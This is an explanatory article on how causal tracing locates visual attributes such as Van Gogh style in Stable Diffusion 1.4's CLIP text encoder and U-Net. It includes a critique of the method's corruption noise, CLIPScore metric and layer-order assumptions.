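# Causal mediation analysis of the CLIP text encoder and the U-Net in Stable Diffusion

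## How does a prompt become an image in Stable Diffusion?

Stable Diffusion is a family of publicly released models that turn a written prompt into an image. Its early versions combine two neural networks. The first, a text encoder, converts the prompt into a list of vectors. In version 1, this encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The second network, the U-Net, starts with random noise and removes a little of it at a time, guided by those vectors, until an image remains.

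The designs of the CLIP text encoder and the U-Net don't determine where either network stores the look of a Van Gogh painting. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses causal mediation analysis to locate it. This method measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable by intervening on that variable. Here the cause is the prompt, the effect is the image, and the intermediate variables are activations, the numbers that each layer outputs. The paper found that many layers matter in the U-Net but only one in the text encoder. How surprising that is depends a good deal on how the two networks are wired, so this section describes the wiring first.

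Basu and colleagues worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The running example here is the prompt "airplane in the style of Van Gogh", which resembles the 560 captions they created to study style.

### From words to vectors

The text encoder works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, gives the vocabulary size as 49,408. Common words get one token each, and rarer words split into several. The sequence always has 77 positions. If each of the example's seven words is a single token, the sequence consists of, in order, a start-of-text token, the seven words, an end-of-text token and 68 padding tokens.

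Each token then becomes a vector of 768 numbers. The encoder looks up a word embedding for the token and adds a position embedding for its place in the sequence, because the attention layers would otherwise have little information about word order. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every later layer adds its output.

Twelve blocks follow. Each has a self-attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which makes 24 layers in all. Basu and colleagues number them from zero, so the first is self-attn-0, the second is mlp-0 and the last is mlp-11. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion's design, write out the updates for a text encoder of their own. CLIP's blocks have the same form. With $x$ for the residual stream, a block computes

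$$x \leftarrow x + \text{SelfAttention}(\text{LayerNorm}(x))$$

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(\text{LayerNorm}(x))$$

Layer normalisation rescales the vector at each position to a standard mean and variance, then applies a learned scale and shift. It changes only the copy of the residual stream that enters each layer. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the output of self-attn-0 stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. A final layer normalisation follows the last block.

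The MLP treats every position separately, so self-attention is the only place in the encoder where information moves from one word to another. For each position $i$ the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, using three learned matrices $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$. In simplified form (CLIP runs twelve such computations, or heads, in parallel, each on a slice of the vector) the output is

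$$o_i = W_{out} \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one, so each position receives a weighted average of values, and the matrix $W_{out}$ converts that average into what the layer adds to the stream.

The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. ("Causal" here refers to reading order, not to causal mediation.) Language models such as GPT need this mask because they predict the next word. CLIP does not predict words, but its designers kept the mask so that they could start from a pretrained language model or add a language-modelling objective later, both of which they left for future work.

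Because of this mask, the encoder has no access to "Gogh" at the position of "Van", so the token could equally refer to a vehicle. At "Gogh", the encoder has access to both words and to "in the style of". The last token of a name is therefore the earliest position whose vector can represent the whole name, and a single attention layer is enough to bring the information there. The mask also prevents changes from affecting earlier positions. If someone alters the word embeddings of "Van" and "Gogh", the vectors at the six positions before them stay the same, while those at the other 71 can change.

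### What the end-of-text and padding positions hold

CLIP's training objective uses the text encoder's output only at the end-of-text token. For each caption in a batch, training projects the final vector at that token into a space shared with images, then pushes it towards the matching image and away from the others. The attention mask lets that position draw on the entire caption, so it serves as a summary.

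Stable Diffusion passes the encoder's vectors at all 77 positions to the U-Net, including dozens that were not scored in CLIP's training. Version 1.4 pads prompts with more end-of-text tokens, so a short prompt produces many vectors that are nearly the same as the summary vector. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, tested how much these vectors affect the image. They collected 458 prompts for which version 1.4 reproduces a training image, zeroed parts of the encoder's output, and compared the new pictures with the originals using a copy-detection score, where anything above 0.5 counted as a copy. When they zeroed the end-of-text and padding vectors and kept the word vectors, the score was 0.04 and the pictures became incoherent. When they zeroed only the word vectors, the score was 0.42 and the pictures kept most of their structure.

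Memorised prompts are an unusual sample, but *STEDiff* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable result for the ordinary prompt "a man riding a bicycle", where a single end-of-text vector was enough to produce a similar image. The paper also found that vectors further along the padding resemble the first end-of-text vector less, and that this resemblance drops more steeply for complicated prompts.

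By the end of the encoder, much of the information about the style has moved from "Gogh" to later positions, so the vector at "Gogh" is probably not the main route by which the style reaches the image. This is compatible with "Gogh" being the crucial position early in the encoder, when later positions can still copy from it. Kim and No point out more generally that a token's importance before encoding does not carry over to the vector at the same position afterwards. The padding also depends on the version, as Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a different CLIP encoder and does not pad with end-of-text tokens.

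### Which CLIP encoder version 1.4 uses

Basu and colleagues describe the text encoder as "CLIP-ViT-L/336px", apparently by mistake. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, whose training section also covers version 1.4, lists it as CLIP ViT-L/14. OpenAI made the 336-pixel model by training ViT-L/14 for one more epoch on higher-resolution images. Both models' text encoders have 12 layers, a width of 768 and 12 attention heads, so the description of the architecture holds either way, though the weights would differ.

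The card also describes the encoder as fixed. Rombach and colleagues had trained their own text encoder jointly with the U-Net, but Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's pretrained encoder unchanged, and only the image side of the model was trained. Anything the encoder represents about Van Gogh therefore comes from CLIP's training, which matched captions to images, and the U-Net had to learn to use the encoder's vectors as they were.

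### From noise to picture

The U-Net does not work on pixels. An autoencoder, trained beforehand, compresses a 512 × 512 colour image into a latent, a grid of 64 × 64 locations with four numbers each, and can expand a latent back into an image. That is 48 times fewer numbers for the U-Net to handle. To train it, the developers take the latent $z_0$ of a captioned image and mix in random noise $\epsilon$:

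$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

The time step $t$ sets the amount of noise through $\alpha_t$, which shrinks as $t$ grows. The U-Net receives $z_t$, $t$ and the text vectors $c$, and learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$ by minimising the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|^2$, where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network.

Generation reverses this process, starting from a grid of pure noise. At each step, the U-Net predicts the noise, and a sampling rule uses the prediction to compute a slightly cleaner latent. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the latent into the picture of the airplane. CompVis used 50 steps in its evaluations. Basu and colleagues sample with DDIM, which in its standard form adds no new randomness during sampling, so the same prompt and starting noise give the same image. This makes it easier to change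 one thing inside the model and compare the results.

The U-Net is named for its shape. Four down blocks process the latent at decreasing resolution, from 64 × 64 to 8 × 8. A middle block works at 8 × 8, and four up blocks then restore the full resolution. Skip connections carry features from the down blocks to the up blocks at the same resolution, so fine detail can bypass the middle block and no single deep layer has to transmit all the information.

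Inside the blocks there are four types of layer:

- ResNet layers apply convolutions, which combine each location with its neighbours. The time step enters the network here, as *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, explains.
- Self-attention layers let every location in the grid draw on every other location. There is no causal mask.
- Cross-attention layers let every location draw on the text vectors.
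- Feedforward layers transform each location separately, like the MLPs in the text encoder.

The last three always come as a group. Basu and colleagues list 70 layers in total, distributed as follows.

| Part of the U-Net | ResNet | Self-attention | Cross-attention | Feedforward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down blocks | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 26 |
| Middle block | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Up blocks | 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 39 |
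| Whole network | 22 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 70 |

The paper's list of U-Net layers labels one ResNet layer in the first down block as self-attention; the table has the correct label. The list also puts the attention groups before the ResNet layers within each down or up block, although the data pass through a ResNet layer first. So layer 0 of the U-Net, a self-attention layer, is not the first layer to act on the latent.

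Cross-attention is the only entrance for the text. It follows the same recipe as self-attention, except that the two sides come from different places. Rombach and colleagues write it as

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \quad K = W_K\,c, \quad V = W_V\,c$$

where $\varphi(z_t)$ stands for the image features that arrive at the layer. The queries come from the image, the keys and values from the text. A location where a wing is forming can put most of its weight on "airplane", say, and receive the value computed from that token. As *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes, this happens at several resolutions, so the prompt can influence both the coarse layout and the finer texture.

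The U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has cross-attention in the three higher-resolution down blocks, the middle block and the three higher-resolution up blocks. The remaining down and up blocks, at 8 × 8, have only ResNet layers. But a later ResNet layer still works on features that earlier cross-attention layers have shaped, so it can carry information about Van Gogh without a direct connection to the text.

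### Exaggerating the prompt

A U-Net that simply follows its training tends to treat the prompt loosely. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the prompt's influence by running the U-Net twice at each step, once with the text vectors and once without a prompt (in practice, with the vectors for an empty one). Writing $w$ for the strength of guidance, Basu and colleagues combine the two predictions as

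$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\big)$$

The difference in brackets is the change that the prompt makes to the prediction, and the formula adds $w$ times that change to the prediction with the prompt. The U-Net can predict with or without a prompt because CompVis dropped the text from 10% of the examples when training version 1.4. The example code on the model card sets the guidance scale to 7.5, which corresponds to $w = 6.5$ here because that scale starts from the prediction without a prompt.

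Guidance also amplifies the effect of small differences in the text vectors, because the formula multiplies any change they cause in the U-Net's prediction by $1 + w$ at every step.

### One pass against fifty

The text encoder runs once per prompt and receives no time step or information about the image. Rombach and colleagues considered giving their encoder the time step, which might have made it more powerful, but decided against it because it would have slowed generation. The U-Net, which has 860 million parameters according to CompVis, runs at every step, on a latent that keeps changing.

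All 16 cross-attention layers receive the same 77 vectors at each of the 50 steps, so the vectors are used 800 times, not counting the passes without a prompt. Each layer has its own $W_K$ and $W_V$, so it computes different keys and values from these vectors. For a given prompt, a layer's keys and values stay the same throughout generation, and only its queries change.

A change inside the text encoder therefore affects the image through all 16 cross-attention layers in the U-Net. A change to just one of those layers leaves the other 15 with the same text vectors as before, so they can still push the image toward the original result. Even if both networks held visual knowledge in the same way, an intervention on a single layer would change the image more easily in the encoder than in the U-Net.

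## How does causal tracing decide which layers matter?

Changing almost any layer in either network would alter the image a little, so causal tracing looks for the layers that carry one particular piece of information, such as the fact that the airplane should look like a Van Gogh. Researchers first corrupt that information at the input, so that the whole model runs without it. Then they restore one layer's activation to what it was with the intact input and check whether the image recovers.

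### Total, direct and indirect effects

The logic of causal tracing predates its use on neural networks. A drug might prevent strokes both by lowering blood pressure and in some other way. Blood pressure is then a mediator, a variable through which part of the drug's effect passes. A trial can measure the total effect by comparing patients who took the drug with those who did not. To find the direct effect, one would hold blood pressure constant and see what difference the drug still makes. Holding variables constant cannot isolate the indirect effect, as Pearl (2013) pointed out in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first presented in 2001. Pearl instead changed the mediator and left the treatment alone, so the patient stays untreated but blood pressure takes the value it would have had with the drug.

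For Stable Diffusion, let $p$ be the clean prompt and $p^*$ the corrupted one. $M(p)$ is the activation of some layer given the prompt $p$, and $Y$ is a score for the image, which depends on the prompt and on that activation. With the letters changed to fit this case, the definitions in *Direct and Indirect Effects: An Information Theoretic Perspective* (2019) are

$$\text{total effect} = Y(p, M(p)) - Y(p^*, M(p^*))$$

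$$\text{natural direct effect} = Y(p, M(p^*)) - Y(p^*, M(p^*))$$

$$\text{natural indirect effect} = Y(p^*, M(p)) - Y(p^*, M(p^*))$$

Each effect is an average, here over captions and random noise. The experimenter can also fix the mediator at a chosen value $m$ and measure the controlled direct effect, $Y(p, m) - Y(p^*, m)$.

The unusual term is $Y(p^*, M(p))$, where the prompt is corrupted but one activation has its clean value. In a neural network, researchers can compute this term by copying the clean activation into the corrupted run. Medical researchers can't observe the equivalent in a patient, so they have to estimate it under assumptions.

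The natural direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. *Robust inference on population indirect causal effects* (2017) gives a split that does:

$$\text{total effect} = \big[Y(p, M(p)) - Y(p, M(p^*))\big] + \big[Y(p, M(p^*)) - Y(p^*, M(p^*))\big]$$

The second bracket is the natural direct effect. The first is an indirect effect that measures the loss from corrupting one activation while everything else stays clean. In a linear system, this loss equals the gain from restoring the same activation in a corrupted run. Neural networks are not linear, so a layer can score highly on one measure and zero on the other.

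In later work on Stable Diffusion, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues use "direct effect" slightly differently. They use it to mean the change in the image when a few cross-attention layers receive a different prompt and the other layers keep the original.

### From gender bias to facts

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). To study gender bias, they treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between the input text and the model's output. Suppose a model tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she". A researcher can change "nurse" to "man", record how one attention head responds, and insert that response into a run on the original sentence. If "he" becomes more likely, part of the bias passes through that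 head.

Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), applied the idea to facts, using the three runs that Basu and colleagues later adapted. They collected 1,000 factual prompts that the language model GPT-2 XL completed correctly. It gave the right word an average probability of 27.0%. In the clean run, they stored the model's activations. In the corrupted run, they added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the words naming the subject, using ten noise samples per prompt. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. In the restored run, they put back one stored vector, at one layer and one token, and let all later computation proceed normally. Restoring the best layer at the subject's last token, usually one in the middle of the network, brought the average probability back up to 19.5%.

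Restoring the final-layer vector at the last token always recovers the full prediction, because the model computes its prediction from that vector. Recovering the prediction is therefore informative only if the restored activation is some distance from the output. Similarly, restoring all 77 of the text encoder's final vectors would reproduce the clean image exactly without showing where the style came from.

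The causal tracing procedure has changed little. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, still use three runs and noise at three standard deviations.

### The procedure in Stable Diffusion

For the caption "airplane in the style of Van Gogh", the version by Basu and colleagues goes as follows.

1. Generate an image in the normal way and store the activations of every layer.
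2. Add Gaussian noise to the word embeddings of "Van" and "Gogh", and generate again.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite the activation of one layer with the stored one.
4. Measure how well the new image matches the original caption.
5. Do steps 3 and 4 for each layer in turn, and average the results over many captions for the same attribute.

The study focuses on four attributes, which have 1,344 captions in all. Restoring the 70 U-Net layers one at a time for every caption would require generating 94,080 images. Doing the same for the 24 text encoder layers would add 32,256 images, even if only the last subject token were restored.

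The noise enters at the bottom of the text encoder, whether the study is of the text encoder or the U-Net. Because "airplane" comes before the corrupted words, the causal mask keeps the noise from reaching it, and the corrupted picture can still show an airplane. In "a blue car", noise on "blue" can spread to "car", so the corruption may affect the object as well as the colour.

Causal tracing copies far more in the U-Net than in the text encoder. In the U-Net, it copies a whole layer's output at every denoising step. At the highest resolution, that means 4,096 locations at each of perhaps 50 steps, or about 200,000 vectors. In the encoder, it copies a single vector, one layer's output at one token, once. Basu's talk slides, *Interpretable Generative AI*, illustrate the encoder test with the caption "Photo of a bottle in a room", restoring the same layer at five different tokens to see when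 the bottle returns. The encoder vector does reach every cross-attention layer, but the U-Net test restores so many more vectors that the numbers of successful layers in the two networks are not directly comparable.

The stored U-Net activations also carry information about the partly denoised image. After the first denoising step of the clean run, the words "Van Gogh" have already influenced the latent, and some steps later the latent itself contains the brushwork. An activation stored at step 20 therefore reflects a half-finished Van Gogh airplane. Copying it into the corrupted run also copies part of that image, so the style may return even if the layer has no special role in producing styles. This cannot fully explain the U-Net results, because many layers fail to restore the attribute. But restoring an attribute through a U-Net layer is weaker evidence that the layer stores it than the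 same result in the text encoder, which receives no input from the image.

The weights stay fixed throughout, and the model recomputes every activation that the researcher does not overwrite. The three runs should also start from the same initial noise, or some of the difference between the images will come from the starting point. The paper does not state whether they do, nor does it give the scale of the noise on the word embeddings or the number of noise draws per caption. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to look for these details in the team's released code or choose their own settings.

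The two passes of classifier-free guidance add a complication. When tracing the encoder, Basu and colleagues leave the pass without a prompt alone. When tracing the U-Net, they write the guided prediction as

$$\hat\epsilon^{\,rest} = \epsilon^{\,rest}_\theta(z_t, c, t) + w\,\big(\epsilon^{\,rest}_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon^{\,rest}_\theta(z_t, t)\big)$$

where *rest* marks a U-Net with one restored layer. As written, the restoration happens in both passes. This affects the size of the result. Suppose that restoring a layer shifts the prediction by $\delta$. If only the pass with the prompt shifts, guidance multiplies the change by $1 + w$. If both passes shift equally, the bracket does not change and only $\delta$ is left. A layer could look important under one arrangement and negligible under the other.

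### The captions

Basu and colleagues built their captions from templates, mostly using the 80 kinds of object in MS-COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

| Attribute | Template | Combinations | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A photo of *object* in *location* | 24 objects, 7 locations | 168 |
| Style | A *object* in the style of *artistic style* | 80 objects, 7 styles | 560 |
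| Colour | A *colour* *object* | 80 objects, 7 colours | 560 |
| Action | An *animal* *action* | 14 animals, 4 actions | 56 |
| Viewpoint | A *object* from the *viewpoint* | 24 objects, 4 viewpoints | 96 |
| Count | A photo of *count* objects in a room | 24 objects, 4 numbers | 96 |

The styles are Monet, Picasso, Dalí, Van Gogh, baroque, Leonardo da Vinci and Michelangelo. For the actions, the team asked ChatGPT for animals that could eat, run, sit and sprint. The list of 24 objects contains "tv" twice, so there are 161 distinct object captions. The action results have the least evidence behind them, since they come from 56 captions and four actions, and running and sprinting look much the same in a still picture.

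The main analysis leaves out viewpoint and count because Stable Diffusion often gets them wrong even with a clean prompt. Tracing needs a correct clean run, so if the model draws five bags for a caption that specifies six, restoring a layer cannot recover the right count. Meng and colleagues dealt with the same problem by keeping only facts that the language model already predicted correctly, while Basu and colleagues excluded whole attributes.

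### From scores to a list of causal layers

Basu and colleagues score each image with CLIPScore, because an image has no equivalent of the probability that a language model assigns to the right answer. A CLIP model converts the image and the original caption into vectors, and the score is their similarity. A layer's indirect effect is the change in CLIPScore when only that layer has its clean activation.

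The two versions of the paper define this change differently. The 2023 preprint takes the absolute value,

$$\big|\,\text{CLIPScore(restored)} - \text{CLIPScore(corrupted)}\,\big|$$

while the version Basu and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2024 keeps the sign. An invented example shows why it matters. Say the clean image scores 0.30 and the corrupted one 0.20, and that restoring each of three layers gives the scores below.

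| Layer (invented) | Restored score | Signed effect | Absolute effect | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.29 | +0.09 | 0.09 | 90% |
| B | 0.21 | +0.01 | 0.01 | 10% |
| C | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −50% |

Layer C ranks above B by absolute effect, even though restoring C made the image worse. Such a layer is plausible because researchers have found attention heads in language models that consistently make the right answer less likely.

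Both versions state that the corrupted score is the same for every layer, so the restored score can be used in place of the effect. This is valid for the signed formula, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the order of the layers. The absolute formula, however, would give the order A, C, B instead of A, B, C. Ranking by restored score is therefore a different and better measure than the one in the preprint.

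The restored score is still a flawed measure of effect because it ignores how much there was to recover. If another caption has a clean score of 0.24 and a corrupted score of 0.22, a layer that restores the image completely gets 0.24, which is less than the 0.25 for a layer that recovers half the loss in the first example. Park and Jo avoid this by dividing each effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs before averaging. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) do the same with CLIP similarity in *Where To Look?*, which traces the image encoders of vision-language models. Their values can be negative, or above 1 when a restored run scores higher than the clean one.

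Basu and colleagues used a CLIPScore threshold to decide which layers were causal. They report that CLIPScore differs little between faithful and unfaithful images, so they set the threshold using human judgement. For each of ten prompts per attribute, people marked the image from each restored layer as faithful or unfaithful to its caption. The team kept the layers that were causal for all ten prompts and computed the average CLIPScore of each. They used the lowest average as the threshold for that attribute and applied it to the full set of captions.

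If only one layer passes the human test, as the encoder results suggest, the threshold is that layer's average over ten prompts. Chance differences between those ten prompts and the full set could then put the layer's full-set average slightly above or below the threshold.

A yes-or-no criterion can also mislead because many components usually contribute to a result. Large contributors can look irrelevant because none of them crosses the cut-off alone, or one can look like the only one that matters because it happens to cross. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this problem and recommends continuous measures for exploratory work. (Activation patching is the broader name for overwriting activations in one run with those from another.) A cut-off can exaggerate the claim that the encoder has only one causal layer, so the scores of the other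 23 layers matter as much as the yes-or-no result.

### Enough to restore, or necessary?

Restoring a layer tests whether its clean activation is enough to bring the attribute back, not whether the model needs that layer. To test the latter, one would copy a corrupted activation into the clean run and see whether the attribute disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend choosing between the two directions with care, since neither result implies the other.

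Restoring a layer in the corrupted run and corrupting it in the clean run can give different results, as the invented scores of 0.20 and 0.30 illustrate. If either of two layers can supply the style alone, restoring one raises the score from 0.20 to 0.30, but corrupting one leaves it at 0.30 because the other still supplies the style. If the style appears only when both layers supply it, restoring one leaves the score at 0.20, while corrupting one lowers it from 0.30 to 0.20. Heimersheim and Nanda compare these cases to OR and AND gates in a circuit. Restoration finds all the parts of an OR gate but misses the inputs to an AND gate.

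The U-Net's cross-attention layers and skip connections allow a lot of redundancy, so finding many layers that can each restore an attribute doesn't show that the model depends on any of them. In the text encoder, if an attribute needs contributions from several layers, restoring them one at a time may find none of them. The successful restoration with self-attn-0 is therefore good evidence that its output can bring the attribute back, but the failures with other layers are much weaker evidence that those layers contribute nothing.

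Basu and colleagues traced only in the restoring direction. Tracing in the breaking direction as well would have helped, though it can also mislead, because language models sometimes have backup components that become active when researchers disable the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so an important component looked less important than it was.

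Restoring a layer also does not show which earlier component supplied its information. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and produces the answer. Restoring the neuron alone is enough to recover the answer, because its clean activation already includes the information the head copied. The result shows only that the information has reached the neuron.

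*Weight Patching* (2026) similarly distinguishes between where information takes effect as the model runs and which parameters it comes from. Patching activations gives evidence only about the first. Basu and colleagues nevertheless describe the layers that pass their test as places where knowledge is "stored". This is easier to justify for self-attn-0, which has only the embeddings before it, than for a layer deep inside the U-Net. But even the vector copied from self-attn-0 depends on both the embeddings and the layer's own weights, and the test cannot separate their effects.

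The results are also specific to the prompts tested. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, describes a successfully patched activation as sufficient "in the target context". In the Stable Diffusion analysis, that context is a few short sentence templates, which hardly resemble the long prompts many people write for image generators.

### What noise does to the network

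Adding noise to the embeddings of "Van Gogh" produces vectors that correspond to no word, not the embeddings of another artist's name. The encoder did not receive such vectors in training, so its layers may respond to them abnormally. The effects measured by tracing can then reflect damage from the noise rather than the loss of information about the artist.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) tests how much the choice of corruption method matters. It compares Gaussian noise with swapping the key words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum", so that the corrupted prompt is still ordinary text. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, noise produced a clear peak in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, two to five times higher than the peak with word swaps.

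Zhang and Nanda used a simpler task to investigate why word swaps and noise give different results. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". GPT-2 small has a group of attention heads that copy the right name into the answer, and on clean prompts these heads put an average attention weight of 0.58 on that name. After a word swap, they showed the same pattern with the names exchanged. After noise, they split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored an earlier group of heads that guides the copying. This fully recovered the model's preference for the right name under word swaps, but only about half of it under noise. They suspect that corrupted information was still reaching the copying heads by other routes.

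If the same happens in CLIP's encoder, noise would create false negatives. When Basu and colleagues restore, say, the output of self-attn-4 at "Gogh", the noisy word embedding remains in the residual stream at that position, and "Van" is still noisy. Later layers combine the restored output with this noise, so the style may not return even if that output contains everything the U-Net needs to produce it.

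Noise may also distort the results for early layers in particular. One head in the first layer of GPT-2 small helps with the names task, but Zhang and Nanda's method classified it as harmful when they used noise. They think this is because the head receives the noisy embeddings directly. Self-attn-0 in the CLIP encoder also receives them directly, so its result could be partly an artefact. Restoring self-attn-0 does bring the attribute back in actual images, but the experiment is worth repeating with another kind of corruption.

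Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words wherever possible and using noise only when no suitable replacement exists. They do not claim that findings based on noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, word swaps gave the sharper peak. They tested only language models with up to 6 billion parameters, and no CLIP encoders.

The amount of noise also affects the results. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with only slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a language model can sometimes still give the right answer, which leaves nothing to restore. Too much noise could cause damage that no single layer can repair. It therefore matters that Basu and colleagues' paper does not give its noise scale.

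Results from vision-language models are similar. Kumar S and colleagues corrupted images with either diffusion-style noise or blur and repeated each test with different random seeds. For Qwen-2.5, the strongest single activation recovered an average of 54% of the lost score under noise (standard deviation 38 percentage points over ten runs) and 80% under blur (standard deviation 9 percentage points).

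For Stable Diffusion, a word swap would be easy to arrange for styles. One could replace "Van Gogh" with another artist whose name has the same number of tokens, restore one layer at a time, and see which artist's style appears. This test would also be narrower than one using noise, which removes everything about the name, including the fact that it is a name. A swap keeps most of that information and changes only which painter the prompt refers to.

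Basu and colleagues restore one layer at a time, which is more careful than the usual practice with language models. Meng and colleagues often restored several neighbouring layers together, and Zhang and Nanda found that this typically raised the peak effect by at least 20% compared with adding up the effects of single layers. Basu and colleagues' results don't have this kind of inflation.

### CLIP as guide and judge

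CLIPScore uses a single number to measure how well an image matches its whole caption. A plain photograph of an airplane already matches much of "airplane in the style of Van Gogh", so the style can account for only part of the score. This may be one reason the gap between faithful and unfaithful images is small. Restoring a layer might also raise the score by making the airplane clearer without changing the style.

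The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because the generator is conditioned on a CLIP text encoder and a CLIP model then scores the images. If CLIP represents Van Gogh mainly as swirling skies, Stable Diffusion may generate swirling skies and receive a high score for them, whether or not an art historian would agree. The noise does not contaminate the scoring, because the scoring model receives the original caption. The human ratings give some protection against gross errors, although they cover only ten prompts per attribute.

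Kumar S and colleagues' work gives another reason for caution. The encoders they traced included CLIP's own image encoder. Across 100 examples, they found almost no correlation (0.062) between an image patch's contribution to the CLIP score and its overlap with the object in the text. One patch recovered 72% of the lost score with an overlap of only 5%. Their overlap measure is strict, since even a small patch inside a large object gets a low value. But several of the most influential patches did not touch the object at all, so a change in CLIPScore may come from the background.

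Comparing two captions would make the score more specific. One could subtract the image's similarity to "a photo of an airplane" from its similarity to the Van Gogh caption. A clearer airplane would raise both similarities, so its effect would largely cancel out. Zhang and Nanda prefer a similar measure for language models, the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers. Heimersheim and Nanda add that this difference can also grow because the wrong answer's score fell, so one should also report the two similarities separately.

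## Where do visual attributes show up in the U-Net?

Basu and colleagues traced the 70 layers of the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found many that could restore a corrupted attribute. They are spread across the down, middle and up blocks, and each attribute has its own set. For every attribute, the paper's appendix shows pictures from a layer that restored it and from one that didn't.

| Attribute | A layer that restored it | Grid | A layer that did not | Grid |
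|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | First self-attention layer, first down block | 64 × 64 | Second cross-attention layer, third down block | 16 × 16 |
| Object | Second ResNet layer, second down block | 32 × 32 | First cross-attention layer, first down block | 64 × 64 |
| Action | Cross-attention layer, middle block | 8 × 8 | Second cross-attention layer, third down block | 16 × 16 |
| Colour | First feedforward layer, second down block | 32 × 32 | Feedforward layer, middle block | 8 × 8 |

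The paper numbers blocks and layers from zero, so it calls the layer that restored objects down-1-resnet-1. When restoration failed for objects, the main object was missing from the picture, and when it failed for actions, the animal was usually not running, sprinting or eating. Most of these results hold for a majority of the prompts, but not all.

Two layers seem specialised. The first self-attention layer restores style but not objects, actions or colours, and the cross-attention layer in the middle block restores only actions. The paper uses down-1-resnet-1 to illustrate objects, but Basu's slides for a later talk list it as active for all attributes, so it would be wrong to call it an object layer.

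Part of the reason may be the type of layer. The layer names in the paper match those in Diffusers, a widely used library for running Stable Diffusion. In that library, an attention or feedforward layer outputs only what it adds to the image features, while a ResNet layer outputs the features it received plus its own contribution. If Basu and colleagues stored the outputs in this form, restoring a ResNet layer replaced the whole main stream of features at that point, while restoring an attention layer replaced only what that layer added. That would give ResNet layers a large advantage. It can't be the full explanation, because Basu's slides include an example of a ResNet layer that fails to restore the style of Van Gogh.

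The causal layers were densest in the up blocks. Basu and colleagues give no counts, and the up blocks contain 39 of the 70 layers, so more than half of the causal layers would be expected there by chance. The up blocks are also closest to the output, where restoration tends to succeed whatever the layer does, so position probably explains some of these successes.

### Are cross-attention layers unimportant?

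Basu and colleagues claim that information about attributes is also present outside the cross-attention layers, and this fits all of their results. Their introduction makes a stronger claim, which surprised them, that the cross-attention layers are not causally important. This would matter a good deal if it were true, because most earlier methods for editing these models changed either the cross-attention layers or the whole U-Net. But their own result for actions contradicts it, since the layer that brings back a running dog is a cross-attention layer.

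Three of the four failures in the table are cross-attention layers, which gives the stronger claim some support. However, this test makes it hard for a cross-attention layer to succeed, because the other 15 still receive the noisy prompt at every step. Restoring one layer at a time would also miss a style that depends on two or three layers together.

### The style layer runs before the prompt arrives

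The result for style seems strange given the layer's position. At each denoising step, the latent passes through an initial convolution and one ResNet layer before reaching the first self-attention layer, which is the supposed style layer. The first cross-attention layer comes right after it, so no text has entered the U-Net at that step when the style layer runs. Its activation depends only on the latent and the time step, and is the same in the passes with and without the prompt.

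If the clean and corrupted runs start from the same noise, the layer's output is identical in both at the first step, so restoring it changes nothing. The outputs differ only from the second step on, once the clean latent has started to turn into a Van Gogh and the corrupted one has not. Any information about Van Gogh in the restored activation must therefore come from the partly finished clean image.

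Basu and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from the order of the layers. Their statement that this layer stores knowledge about style is therefore hard to defend. The layer's weights may help to develop brushwork already in the latent, but they cannot turn the words "Van Gogh" into brushwork, because the layer has no access to the words.

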